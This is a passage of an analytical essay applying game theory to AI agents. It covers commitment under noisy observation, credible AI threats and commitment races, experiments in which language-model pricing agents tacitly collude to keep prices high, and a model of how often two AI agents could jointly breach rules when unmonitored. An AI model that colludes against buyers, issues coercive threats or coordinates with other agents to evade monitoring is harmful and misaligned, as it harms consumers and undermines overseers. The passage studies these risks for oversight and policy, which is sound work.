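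This reply extends to many other games. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with exact observation is always close to an equilibrium of the game with small observation errors. Bhaskar (2009) gives an exception in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*. The leader has to buy something she needs from a supplier who sets the price, and no mixed equilibrium comes close to the commitment outcome. If she is undecided, the supplier has a reason to cut the price slightly to make the sale certain, and she then no longer chooses at random.

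A small cost of looking at the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as an error can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard models of competing firms, the leader gains nothing from committing if the follower has to pay even a little to look. In Bagwell's game, however, a mixed equilibrium again preserves the commitment. If looking costs 0.01, the leader plays S 99% of the time in this equilibrium, while the follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader then gets 5 on average.

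### Which equilibrium to expect

At an error rate of 1%, the leader gets 4 in one equilibrium and 4.99 in another. (In a third, she plays C 99% of the time and gets 4.01.)

The case for 4 is that the pure equilibrium is strict, meaning either player would lose by switching alone. The mixed equilibrium needs the follower to randomise at exactly the right rate, though he gains nothing by choosing that rate over another. If he answered an observed C with S half the time instead of 49% of the time, the leader would always play C. In many models in which players learn from experience, both end up playing C.

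The case for 4.99 is that van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection, which builds on earlier work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, selects the mixed equilibrium. The leader would also play S against a follower who believed every signal, so the commitment can hold even if he doesn't get the rate exactly right. It fails only if he ignores too many of the signals that she has broken it.

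Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, with money payoffs that created the same incentives. Each leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong letter on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope. Nobody met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many leaders chose S.

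| Accuracy of the signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fit only the first round, and only when the error rate was 10%. With experience, most leaders committed, and more did so with a 1% error rate than with no errors. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the session without errors understood the game at once and became bored.

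Most followers treated the signal as accurate. When a noisy signal showed S, they answered with C only 7.5% of the time. With a 1% error rate, ignoring the signal would have earned a follower only 1.6 pfennigs more per round against a leader who always played S. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who don't pursue such small gains than about an AI agent that does.

Private information can give even an exact reasoner a reason to believe the signal. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) reconsiders Bagwell's problem with a leader who knows something about herself that the follower does not. To see how this can restore the value of commitment, suppose that 2% of leaders always play S, another 2% always play C, and the rest choose freely, with the error rate still at 1%.

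The chance that the follower faces a leader who always plays C and sees her move correctly is 0.02 × 0.99, or 0.0198. Even if every other leader plays S, the chance that he faces one of them and misreads her move as C is only 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098. C is therefore his better reply when he sees C. By the same calculation, S is his better reply when he sees S, even if every leader who can choose plays C. Because he acts on whichever signal he sees, a leader who can choose plays S and gets 4.98. This is now the only equilibrium.

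The leader's commitment holds as long as each unusual kind of leader is more common than the follower's errors in observing her action. Leaders who sometimes play the wrong action by accident have the same effect, provided they slip more often than the follower misreads them. So the leader's commitment is safer when the follower has a little real doubt about what she will do than when he feels certain.

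### Doubts about whether anyone can see

In Bagwell's game, the follower always sees a letter, and both players know how often it is wrong. But a leader may not know whether the follower can see her choice at all. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, study players who are unsure about this, about each other's beliefs about it, and so on through every level of belief.

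In the working paper, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021) give an example in which two players each have three actions. One matching pair of actions gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 and Player 2 a payoff of 2, another reverses these payoffs, a third gives each player 1, and every other combination gives both 0. If it is common knowledge that neither player can see the other's choice, any action can be rational. Now suppose Player 1 moves first and both players know her choice is hidden, but Player 2 thinks she believes it is common knowledge that he can see it. He expects her to choose her action from the pair that gives her 4, so he chooses his action from that pair. If she knows he thinks this, she chooses hers too, and if he knows that she knows, he still chooses his. She still gets 4 if the players share any finite number of levels of knowledge that her choice is hidden.

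More generally, Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that if the outcome a leader would commit to is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, she gets that outcome for almost all beliefs about whether the follower can see her choice. A slight change in beliefs is enough to remove any exception. The result requires common knowledge that the leader cannot see the follower's choice.

The result may explain the findings of a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which each of two players preferred a different way of coordinating. When they chose simultaneously, 62% of first players and 65% of second players chose the action that suited them. When the first player moved earlier but the second could not see her choice, 88% of first players and 30% of second players did so.

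These doubts have the opposite effect to those in the email game. In the game of acting and waiting, both players would commit to acting if they could. So if their only doubts are about who can see whose choice, both act for almost all beliefs, even when a player who acts alone loses more than she would gain. The same kind of chain runs through the players' beliefs in both games, but in the email game it starts from a player who is certain to wait, while here it starts from a player who acts because she knows that the other will see her and follow.

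A prediction about coordination therefore depends on which doubts the agents are likely to have. Penta and Zuazo-Garin assume that the players have no doubts about the payoffs. If players could also be uncertain over a rich enough range of payoffs, Weinstein and Yildiz's result would apply again and the sharp prediction would be lost.

The general result doesn't cover Bagwell's game, because the leader would switch to C if she could count on the follower playing S. But the commitment survives moderate doubt about whether he sees her choice. Suppose he sees it exactly with probability v and otherwise knows that he has seen nothing. If she always plays S, he plays S when he sees nothing, so switching to C would give her an expected payoff of 4v + 6(1 − v). This is no more than the 5 she gets from playing S if v is at least one half. So a 40% chance that he sees nothing harms the commitment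 less than a 1% chance that he sees the wrong letter.

### Threats and promises by AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) says that an actor commits to a course of action when going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. An AI system might commit to erasing private information after using it, which people cannot reliably do. But the same ability can make threats credible. Ransomware works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment, and AI-controlled weapons could back threats with complicated conditions.

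Errors of observation matter when the committed agent would like to break its commitment while the other side responds as if it were kept. That is often true of promises. For example, an agent that promised to erase the other side's private information may prefer to keep it. If the other side is sure that the agent will erase the information, it dismisses any noisy sign to the contrary, so the agent can break its promise. Bagwell's argument then applies, and the most we can expect is an equilibrium like the mixed one, in which the agent nearly always keeps its promise.

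A successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. If the victim gives in and the threat took no resources to set up, the agent gains nothing by dropping it, so small errors in what the victim observes don't change the outcome. The victim also doesn't need to be sure that the threat is real. If the threat would cause a loss of 100 and the demand is for 10, giving in is better when the threat is more than 10% likely to be carried out. If a threat takes a lot of resources to set up, the agent would rather bluff, and a victim who felt certain of the threat would ignore evidence of a bluff. Even so, harmful threats may depend less on exact observation than helpful promises do.

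The value of a commitment can also depend on how precisely the other side can observe it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In Bagwell's game, a leader can commit to playing S only slightly more than half the time and S is still the follower's better reply, which gives her a payoff of nearly 5.5. But the follower has to know the probability. He could learn it by reading her program, but he would need several thousand observations of her play to tell 51% from 49%. Researchers who study security patrols often assume that an attacker has watched long enough to learn the defender's probabilities. Conitzer (2016) examines in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* what happens when the attacker can observe only some aspects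 of the patrols.

A system that carries out threats automatically also has to observe the other side correctly. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It could deter an enemy who only thought it might work, but a false alarm could have been catastrophic. If such a system had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be almost 5%. Hammond and colleagues describe a smaller case from the Iraq war in 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to overrule the system but trusted it.

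They recommend keeping people involved in such decisions, but note that a threat may be credible only if no person can intervene. This conflict is less severe when the threatened loss is large. If an attacker would gain 1 from an unpunished attack and lose 10 from a punished one, any chance of punishment above 1 in 11 deters the attack. An operator who would approve retaliation only one time in five is therefore still a deterrent, and can stop most responses to a false alarm.

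### Racing to commit

If committing first is an advantage, agents may hurry to do it. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race among AI assistants, in which those that can commit most credibly get their way at the expense of others.

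Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the danger is greatest for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and gives in to a credible threat when its reputation doesn't matter enough for it to resist. It therefore wants others to learn of its commitments before it learns of theirs. The order that matters is the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in time.

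If two agents commit without knowing what the other has done, the result can be a disaster. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

A simple bargaining game shows how much the race to commit depends on observation. Two agents divide 10 units, and each can lock in a demand for 8 beforehand. If neither does, they get 5 each. If one does, and the other has not committed and learns of the demand in time, the other accepts 2. If the other doesn't learn of the demand in time or has locked in its own, talks fail and both get nothing.

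If agents observe each other's commitments without error, an agent does better to lock in its demand when the other is less than 60% likely to do the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent locks in its demand 60% of the time, so talks fail 36% of the time and each agent's average payoff is 3.2 instead of 5. There are also two equilibria in which one agent always locks in its demand and the other always waits.

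Suppose that an agent that waits learns of the other's demand only with probability v. Committing against a waiting agent then yields 8v, which is more than 5 only if v is above 0.625. If v is 0.9, each agent in the symmetric equilibrium still commits 55% of the time. The race to commit therefore does not require exact observation. It weakens gradually as v falls and stops at 0.625. Small errors do not remove the loss in chicken either, because one driver going straight and the other swerving is already an equilibrium when neither can see the other's choice.

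Making agents easier to read can therefore strengthen the incentive to race to commit first. The follower in Bagwell's game similarly does worse when he can see the leader's commitment, getting 2 if he sees it exactly and 4 if he can't see it at all. An agent that could prove it would ignore other agents' early demands would give them less reason to make any. But that is itself a commitment, and it leads to a collision if the other side has already locked in its demand.

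One objection is that sensible agents would foresee a disastrous clash and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, rejects the claim that agents face this time pressure (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or start costly fights. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than people can by changing its own code, and that reputation might restrain it less. He does not claim to be certain that races will be a serious problem.

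Hammond and colleagues propose that agents should be able to renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. That would help the two AIs with different ideas of fairness, though an agent known to renegotiate easily would find it harder to get its first demand accepted. They also suggest giving each AI agent a unique identifier so it can build up a reputation. An agent can gain a reputation for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment afterwards. Reputation requires the agents to meet again, or to hear from others who have dealt with them, but nobody has to read a program or see a commitment exactly.

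## Pricing agents that keep prices high over repeated rounds

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without reading each other's programs or binding themselves in advance, because each can respond later to what the other does now. Sellers can use this to keep prices high. A shop could win customers by undercutting a rival, but it may hold back if it expects the rival to cut its prices too. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because the sellers make no agreement. As firms hand pricing over to software, competition authorities worry that the software will collude too.

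### When the future outweighs a quick gain

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections. In each round, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. For sellers, cooperating means charging the high price. Each round counts d times as much as the one before it, where d lies between 0 and 1, so a high d means the players are patient.

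Under *permanent punishment*, both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating earns 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, or 2/(1 − d). Defecting earns 3 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 2/(1 − d) is at least 3, which means d is at least 1/3.

This calculation assumes that the other player has also adopted permanent punishment, but he might instead defect from the start. Adding the payoffs of all later rounds to the first round's payoffs turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

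| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2/(1 − d), 2/(1 − d) | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better to cooperate if she thinks Player 2 will cooperate with probability above (1 − d)/(2d). She has to be certain of this when d is 1/3, 75% confident when d is 0.4, 50% confident when d is 1/2, and only about 6% confident when d is 0.9. So cooperation is risk-dominant only if d is above 1/2. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* measures how risky cooperation is with the same kind of comparison, between a cooperative equilibrium and constant defection.

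### Small doubts in every round

Between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a small doubt about the payoffs can eliminate it. *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2011) extended Kajii and Morris's test to repeated play by allowing such a doubt in every round.

The working version, Chassang and Takahashi (2009), includes an example much like the email game. In each round, a number from 1 to 1,000 comes up at random. If it is 1,000, Player 1 faces a temptation so large that she is sure to defect. Player 1 sees the exact number, while Player 2 sees either that number or the one below it, with equal probability.

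When d is 0.4, each player needs 75% confidence that the other will cooperate before cooperating. If Player 2 sees 999, the true number is equally likely to be 999 or 1,000, so he thinks there is at least an even chance that Player 1 will defect, and he defects. If she sees 999, there is an even chance that he saw 999 too, so she defects as well. The same reasoning applies at 998 and at every number down to 1. Permanent punishment then fails to support cooperation even in the ordinary rounds, which make up 999 in every 1,000. When d is 0.6, each player needs only one-third confidence, so an even chance that Player 1 will defect is no longer enough to make Player 2 defect at 999, and the reasoning does not carry down to lower numbers.

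Chassang and Takahashi's general theorem reduces the repeated game to single rounds. An equilibrium is robust if and only if, after every possible history, the actions it prescribes are robust in the one-round game that includes the payoffs of later rounds. With two players and two actions, this usually means checking risk dominance. The example fits the theorem. If the payoffs are halved to match their scale, a player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 0.5 by cooperating with a defector. Permanent punishment is an equilibrium if d/(1 − d) is at least the gain, so d must be at least 1/3. It is robust if d/(1 − d) exceeds the sum of the gain and the loss, so d must exceed 1/2.

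Permanent punishment does badly because it also hurts the victim. A player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1 immediately and earns nothing afterward, so she has a strong reason to defect first if she suspects the other will defect. *Selective punishment* removes that reason. A player who defects alone must cooperate in the next round while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. If both defect at once, they defect forever. (Chassang and Takahashi let a random draw decide how long the punishment lasts, but one round is enough here.) The table gives Player 1's total payoff from each first move when d is 0.4.

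| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment: cooperate | 3.33 | −1 |
| Permanent punishment: defect | 3 | 0 |
| Selective punishment: cooperate | 3.33 | 0.73 |
| Selective punishment: defect | 3.13 | 0 |

Under selective punishment, Player 1 does better by cooperating whatever Player 2 does, so doubts about Player 2 no longer matter. With these payoffs, the scheme is robust at every d above 1/3. It remains robust even if the players start from very different prior beliefs, as separately trained agents might. Permanent punishment is not robust to such differences at any d, because defecting is always the best reply to a player who defects.

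No punishment scheme can make cooperation robust if a player loses too much by cooperating alone. If the lone cooperator lost 10 instead of 1 and d were still 0.4, permanent punishment would remain an equilibrium under common knowledge, since that calculation does not include the loss. But later rounds could never make up for a loss of 10, and Chassang and Takahashi prove that constant defection is then the only robust equilibrium. By contrast, if players are very patient and what they observe is informative enough about everyone's actions, robustness rules out almost none of the payoffs they could otherwise reach.

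### Records that do not quite match

So far both players have seen exactly what happened in earlier rounds. But a seller may see only its own sales and have to guess whether a bad month came from a rival's price cut or weak demand. If two sellers see slightly different records, one may start a punishment the other does not know about.

*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) studies this problem with the same payoffs. Each round produces a good or a bad result. Suppose a good result has probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. If both players see the same result, cooperating until the first bad one and then defecting forever is an equilibrium when d is above 0.59.

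Now suppose each player sees her own copy of the result, and the copies almost always agree. Player 1 sees a bad result and starts to defect. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Player 2 saw a good one and is still cooperating. But then she sees ten good results in a row. Each is 2.5 times as likely if he is cooperating as if he is defecting, so by the tenth she is about 90% sure that he never saw the bad result. With d at 0.8, she would do better to cooperate again, although the strategy requires her to defect forever. Such a run is very rare, but it can happen, so the strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

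Unlimited memory causes the trouble because one disagreement between the players' records can leave them following different parts of the plan forever. If a strategy depends only on the last few results, which is called *bounded recall*, any disagreement soon drops out of both records, and each player can stay confident that the other is following the same part of the plan. Mailath and Morris prove that every strict equilibrium with bounded recall remains an equilibrium if the players' records are close enough to public. They also prove that if the private signals are varied enough, a large class of strategies in which early results can matter forever are not equilibria, however close the records are to public.

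Their negative result concerns particular strategies, so players with private records may still be able to cooperate. Other researchers have built cooperative equilibria in which players randomise. *Folk theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) studies how much players can achieve with limited memory. A public channel would also help, because players could compare records and agree on when a punishment starts and ends.

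A strategy can do well on one of the two tests and poorly on the other. Selective punishment holds up well under doubts about payoffs, but it requires the players to agree on who defected, and its permanent response to joint defection needs unlimited memory.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices by themselves. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates from the results. Two such programs set prices repeatedly without exchanging messages. Prices settled above the competitive level, and when one program cut its price, the other cut its own, then both gradually raised prices again over several rounds. But the programs took a long time to train and a competitor could easily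 exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of them in the same market for 300 rounds. Before each round, each model received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and it was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer.

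If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's sales are

100x / (x + y + 1), where x = e^(4(2 − p)) and y = e^(4(2 − r)),

and each unit costs it 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price, is 1.47. The price that maximises their joint profit, the monopoly price, is 1.92. The formula gives the following profits for one seller in one round.

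| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

With only these two prices, the market is a prisoner's dilemma. Under permanent punishment, the high price is an equilibrium if d is at least 0.21, and it is risk-dominant if d is above 0.54. Calvano and his co-authors set d at 0.95, well above both thresholds, so a theorist who knew only this would expect the high price to withstand small doubts.

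Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running GPT-4 21 times with each. The first repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. GPT-4 set prices above the competitive level with both prompts. Prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. The average price with the second was 1.69. When one seller had the first prompt and its rival had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price.

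In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. Both were roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, so the effect had persisted through two years of progress in language models.

### Changing the sellers

Real competitors may differ in their software, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these one at a time, with ten runs for each combination. They used the same market, with sellers running on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompt stated the value of d, which was 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

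| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

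In a simple model, a seller notices a rival's defection with probability m, and both sellers learn of any defection that it notices. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, permanent punishment deters defection only if the rival's d is at least 1/(1 + 2m). The threshold is 1/3 if the seller notices every defection, 1/2 if it notices half of them and 0.83 if it notices one in ten. Collusion, like a commitment that is sometimes overlooked, can therefore survive missed defections if the players are patient enough. But the model assumes that the sellers always agree on whether a punishment has begun, so it leaves out the problem that Mailath and Morris identified.

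In the experiment, one seller could not see its rival's prices but could see its own sales fall. Prices still dropped most of the way to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for antitrust action against data sharing between competitors.

A larger model paired with a smaller one took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equal models, but the final price was almost the same. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Differences between agents therefore do not always make collusion harder, though Drexler's list of conditions might suggest that they do.

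Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks up as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 as the baseline, but more sellers should push the competitive price down. Using the demand formula to recalculate the baseline for each number of sellers, with the other settings unchanged, should therefore give higher percentages.

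| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 15% |

On this calculation, three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Collusion weakened beyond three sellers but did not disappear at five. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15% more than the competitive price.

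Some evidence from real markets suggests that the mix of sellers matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models as sellers in a market where both buyers and sellers post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator could reduce collusion, but pressure to act urgently could keep it going.

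### Whether beliefs hold the prices up

High prices alone do not show that agents reason about each other's beliefs. A Q-learning program only estimates what its own actions are worth and has no beliefs about its rival's beliefs. Banchio and Mantegazza propose that such programs can collude because a statistical link forms between the programs' estimates as they learn.

Language models can at least write about what a rival might do. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars among the 88,419 in the sellers' plans, and most of them were about wanting to avoid one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset earlier runs to a particular round, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting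 lowered it by about the same amount.

So an expectation about the rival's response does affect the price. But going from "if I cut my price" to "my rival will cut too" takes only one step of reasoning. The email game requires many steps, and the experiment gives no sign that the models take them.

The models also seem to punish price cuts too mildly to sustain the prices they reach. Under the prompt that led to the highest prices, a seller whose rival cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own next price by only about 0.01 on average, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival's price stayed down. If sellers responded just as mildly to large cuts, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 per round instead of 33.7. A seller that optimised exactly would discover this and undercut. The sellers may react more strongly to large cuts than to small ones, or they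 may be avoiding a price war that would never happen.

Other results support this. When Fish and colleagues told sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction, and the sellers wrote about price wars more often. The instruction did not say how strong the preference should be, however, and when Keppo and colleagues explicitly set d to 0, prices fell to the competitive level. In the double auctions, sellers that colluded more often made less profit overall, which is hard to explain if they were carefully pursuing profit.

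Shared training may partly explain why these agents keep prices high. Two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 settled on a high price together, while a language model and a Q-learning program did not. Models trained on the same textbooks and business writing may all treat price wars as bad and stable prices as sensible. But a Q-learning program differs from a language model in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Keppo and colleagues state that their experiments do not identify the mechanism, and Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training makes models avoid price wars.

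If habits and rough expectations keep prices high, small doubts about what a rival believes should have little effect, because no agent follows the chain of reasoning that would magnify them. Relying on such doubts to prevent collusion would be a mistake, particularly since patient sellers are far above the risk-dominance threshold. Prices should be more sensitive to a change of prompt, less information about rivals, or a competitor that tests whether undercutting is profitable. More capable models might learn to undercut, which would lower prices, or to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable.

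Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would set d to 0.4, since the main runs of Keppo and colleagues used only 0 and 0.95. At 0.4, the high price in the two-price version of the market is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, so agents that reason exactly should abandon it after a small, suitably arranged doubt, while agents that follow a habit should not. The second would give two sellers price records that occasionally disagree. The sellers tested so far saw the rival's prices either exactly or not at all, and the notes they carry from round to round could preserve a single disagreement long after it has dropped out of the 100 rounds of history.

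## Limits on joint action when nobody knows what the agents know

Someone who oversees AI agents may know what the agents stand to gain or lose, but rarely knows which logs they have read, what they have told each other, or what each thinks the others know. Most predictions in the earlier sections depend on such details. An analyst can avoid this dependence by using *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of facts and actions that could arise in equilibrium if the agents knew what the analyst assumes they know, and possibly more. If no such pattern exceeds a certain limit, the limit holds whatever else the agents know.

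### A mediator who recommends actions

A hypothetical mediator sees the facts and any information the agents already have. It privately recommends an action to each agent, using a rule that all the agents know and that may be partly random. An agent advised to act learns something about the facts and about the advice the others probably received. The rule is *obedient* if no agent, after learning this, can do better than follow its recommendation.

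Let ψ(θ, t, a) be the probability that the facts are θ, the agents' existing information is t, and the recommended actions are a. The rule is obedient if, for every agent i, all information t_i it might have, every recommendation a_i and every alternative action b_i,

Σ ψ(θ, t, a) × [u_i(a_i, a_−i, θ) − u_i(b_i, a_−i, θ)] ≥ 0.

Here u_i is agent i's payoff and a_−i is the other agents' actions. The sum runs over the possible facts, the other agents' information and their recommendations. The bracket is agent i's gain from following its recommendation instead of switching to b_i. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a rule that satisfies all these inequalities.

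Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, proved that these rules produce exactly the outcomes that can arise in ordinary equilibrium when the agents have at least the assumed information. In any equilibrium where the agents receive extra signals, each signal can be replaced with a recommendation to take the action the agent chooses after seeing it. That action was optimal after each of the signals that led to it, so it is still optimal when the agent knows only that one of them occurred. Conversely, the recommendations of an obedient rule can serve as the extra signals, and following them is an equilibrium.

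*Information Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Morris (2019), distinguishes the literal case, in which someone chooses what the agents learn, from the metaphorical one, in which no mediator has to exist and an analyst imagines one to work out what could happen. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the highest or lowest possible frequency of any behaviour.

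If the facts are certain and the agents have no private information, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so no information can lead agents of this sort to cooperate in a single round.

### Two agents that may act or hold

Suppose two AI agents can each act or hold, where acting means taking part in a joint breach of the rules. The state is good if nobody is monitoring, which has probability 0.2. An agent that acts gains 1 if the state is good and the other agent acts too. Otherwise it loses 2. An agent that holds gets 0. The analyst assumes the agents know these numbers but makes no assumption about what else they know.

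Let s be the probability that the state is good and both agents act, and let w be the probability that a particular agent acts without success. For the advice to act, the inequality becomes

s − 2w ≥ 0.

An agent needs to succeed in two out of three attempts to break even, and it can succeed in at most 20% of all cases (s ≤ 0.2). It can therefore fail in at most 10% of all cases (w ≤ 0.1), so it acts at most 30% of the time. If both agents act in the bad state, both attempts fail, so this happens at most 10% of the time.

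A simple signal reaches both limits. Both agents see a light that is always on in the good state and on one time in eight in the bad state. The light is on 30% of the time, and the state is then good with probability two thirds. If each agent expects the other to act when the light is on, acting has an average payoff of 0, so neither loses by acting. When the light is off, the state is certainly bad and both hold.

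Vague information therefore allows more action than either full knowledge or none. Agents that always know the state act at most 20% of the time, while those that know only that the state favors acting with probability 0.2 never act, because they would lose 1.4 on average by acting even if the other agent always joined in.

The agents might also never act, whatever they know. If each expects the other to hold, acting loses 2 even in the good state. The theory alone therefore puts the frequency of joint action anywhere from 0 to 30%.

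An overseer may also care how often at least one agent acts. By this measure, the agents can do more damage if they see separate signals. Suppose both act in the good state, while in the bad state Agent 1 acts alone in 10% of all cases and Agent 2 acts alone in another 10%. Each agent still breaks even, but at least one now acts 40% of the time.

The limits change smoothly with the size of the loss.

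| Loss from acting without success | One agent acts, at most | Both act in the bad state, at most | At least one acts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

If the state is good with probability g and the loss is L, an agent acts with probability at most g(1 + 1/L), capped at 1. This limit does not jump at a loss of 1, where the gain equals the loss and the robust equilibrium of a coordination game switches. The formula also suggests that an overseer does better to reduce the share of unmonitored cases than to increase the loss. If the good state is an unmonitored case, 20% of cases are unmonitored and the loss is 2, the limit is 30%. Halving the share of unmonitored cases lowers the limit to 15%, while doubling the loss lowers it only to 25%, and no loss, however large, lowers it below 20%.

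### What the agents already know

Bergemann and Morris's 2016 article also shows that the set of possible outcomes shrinks as the agents' starting information improves, because a better-informed agent would refuse recommendations on more occasions. For example, suppose both agents see the result of a test that identifies the state correctly with some probability. With a loss of 2, the highest frequency at which an agent can act is as follows:

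| Accuracy of the test | An agent acts, at most |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 95% | 24.5% |
| 99% | 20.9% |
| 100% | 20% |

The test makes no difference until its accuracy passes 89%, because up to that point a favourable result alone does not make acting worthwhile. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in an example with one firm deciding whether to invest.

Better information also sets a minimum on how often a single decision-maker acts. In that example, the good and bad states are equally likely, and investing gains 0.55 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. A firm with a signal that is right 90% of the time invests in at least 72% of good cases, whatever else it learns. The two agents have no such minimum because each needs the other to act too. Even with perfect information about monitoring, they can still both hold if each expects the other to.

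Whether shared or private signals lead to more action depends on how one agent's choice affects the other's incentives. Bergemann and Morris extend their example to two firms and a government that wants as much investment as possible. If each firm gains an extra 0.1 when both invest, the government should send both the same signal, which can get them both to invest in about 72% of bad cases. If each firm instead loses 0.05 when both invest, the government should send private signals so that exactly one firm invests in each bad case.

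### How far the limit applies to AI agents

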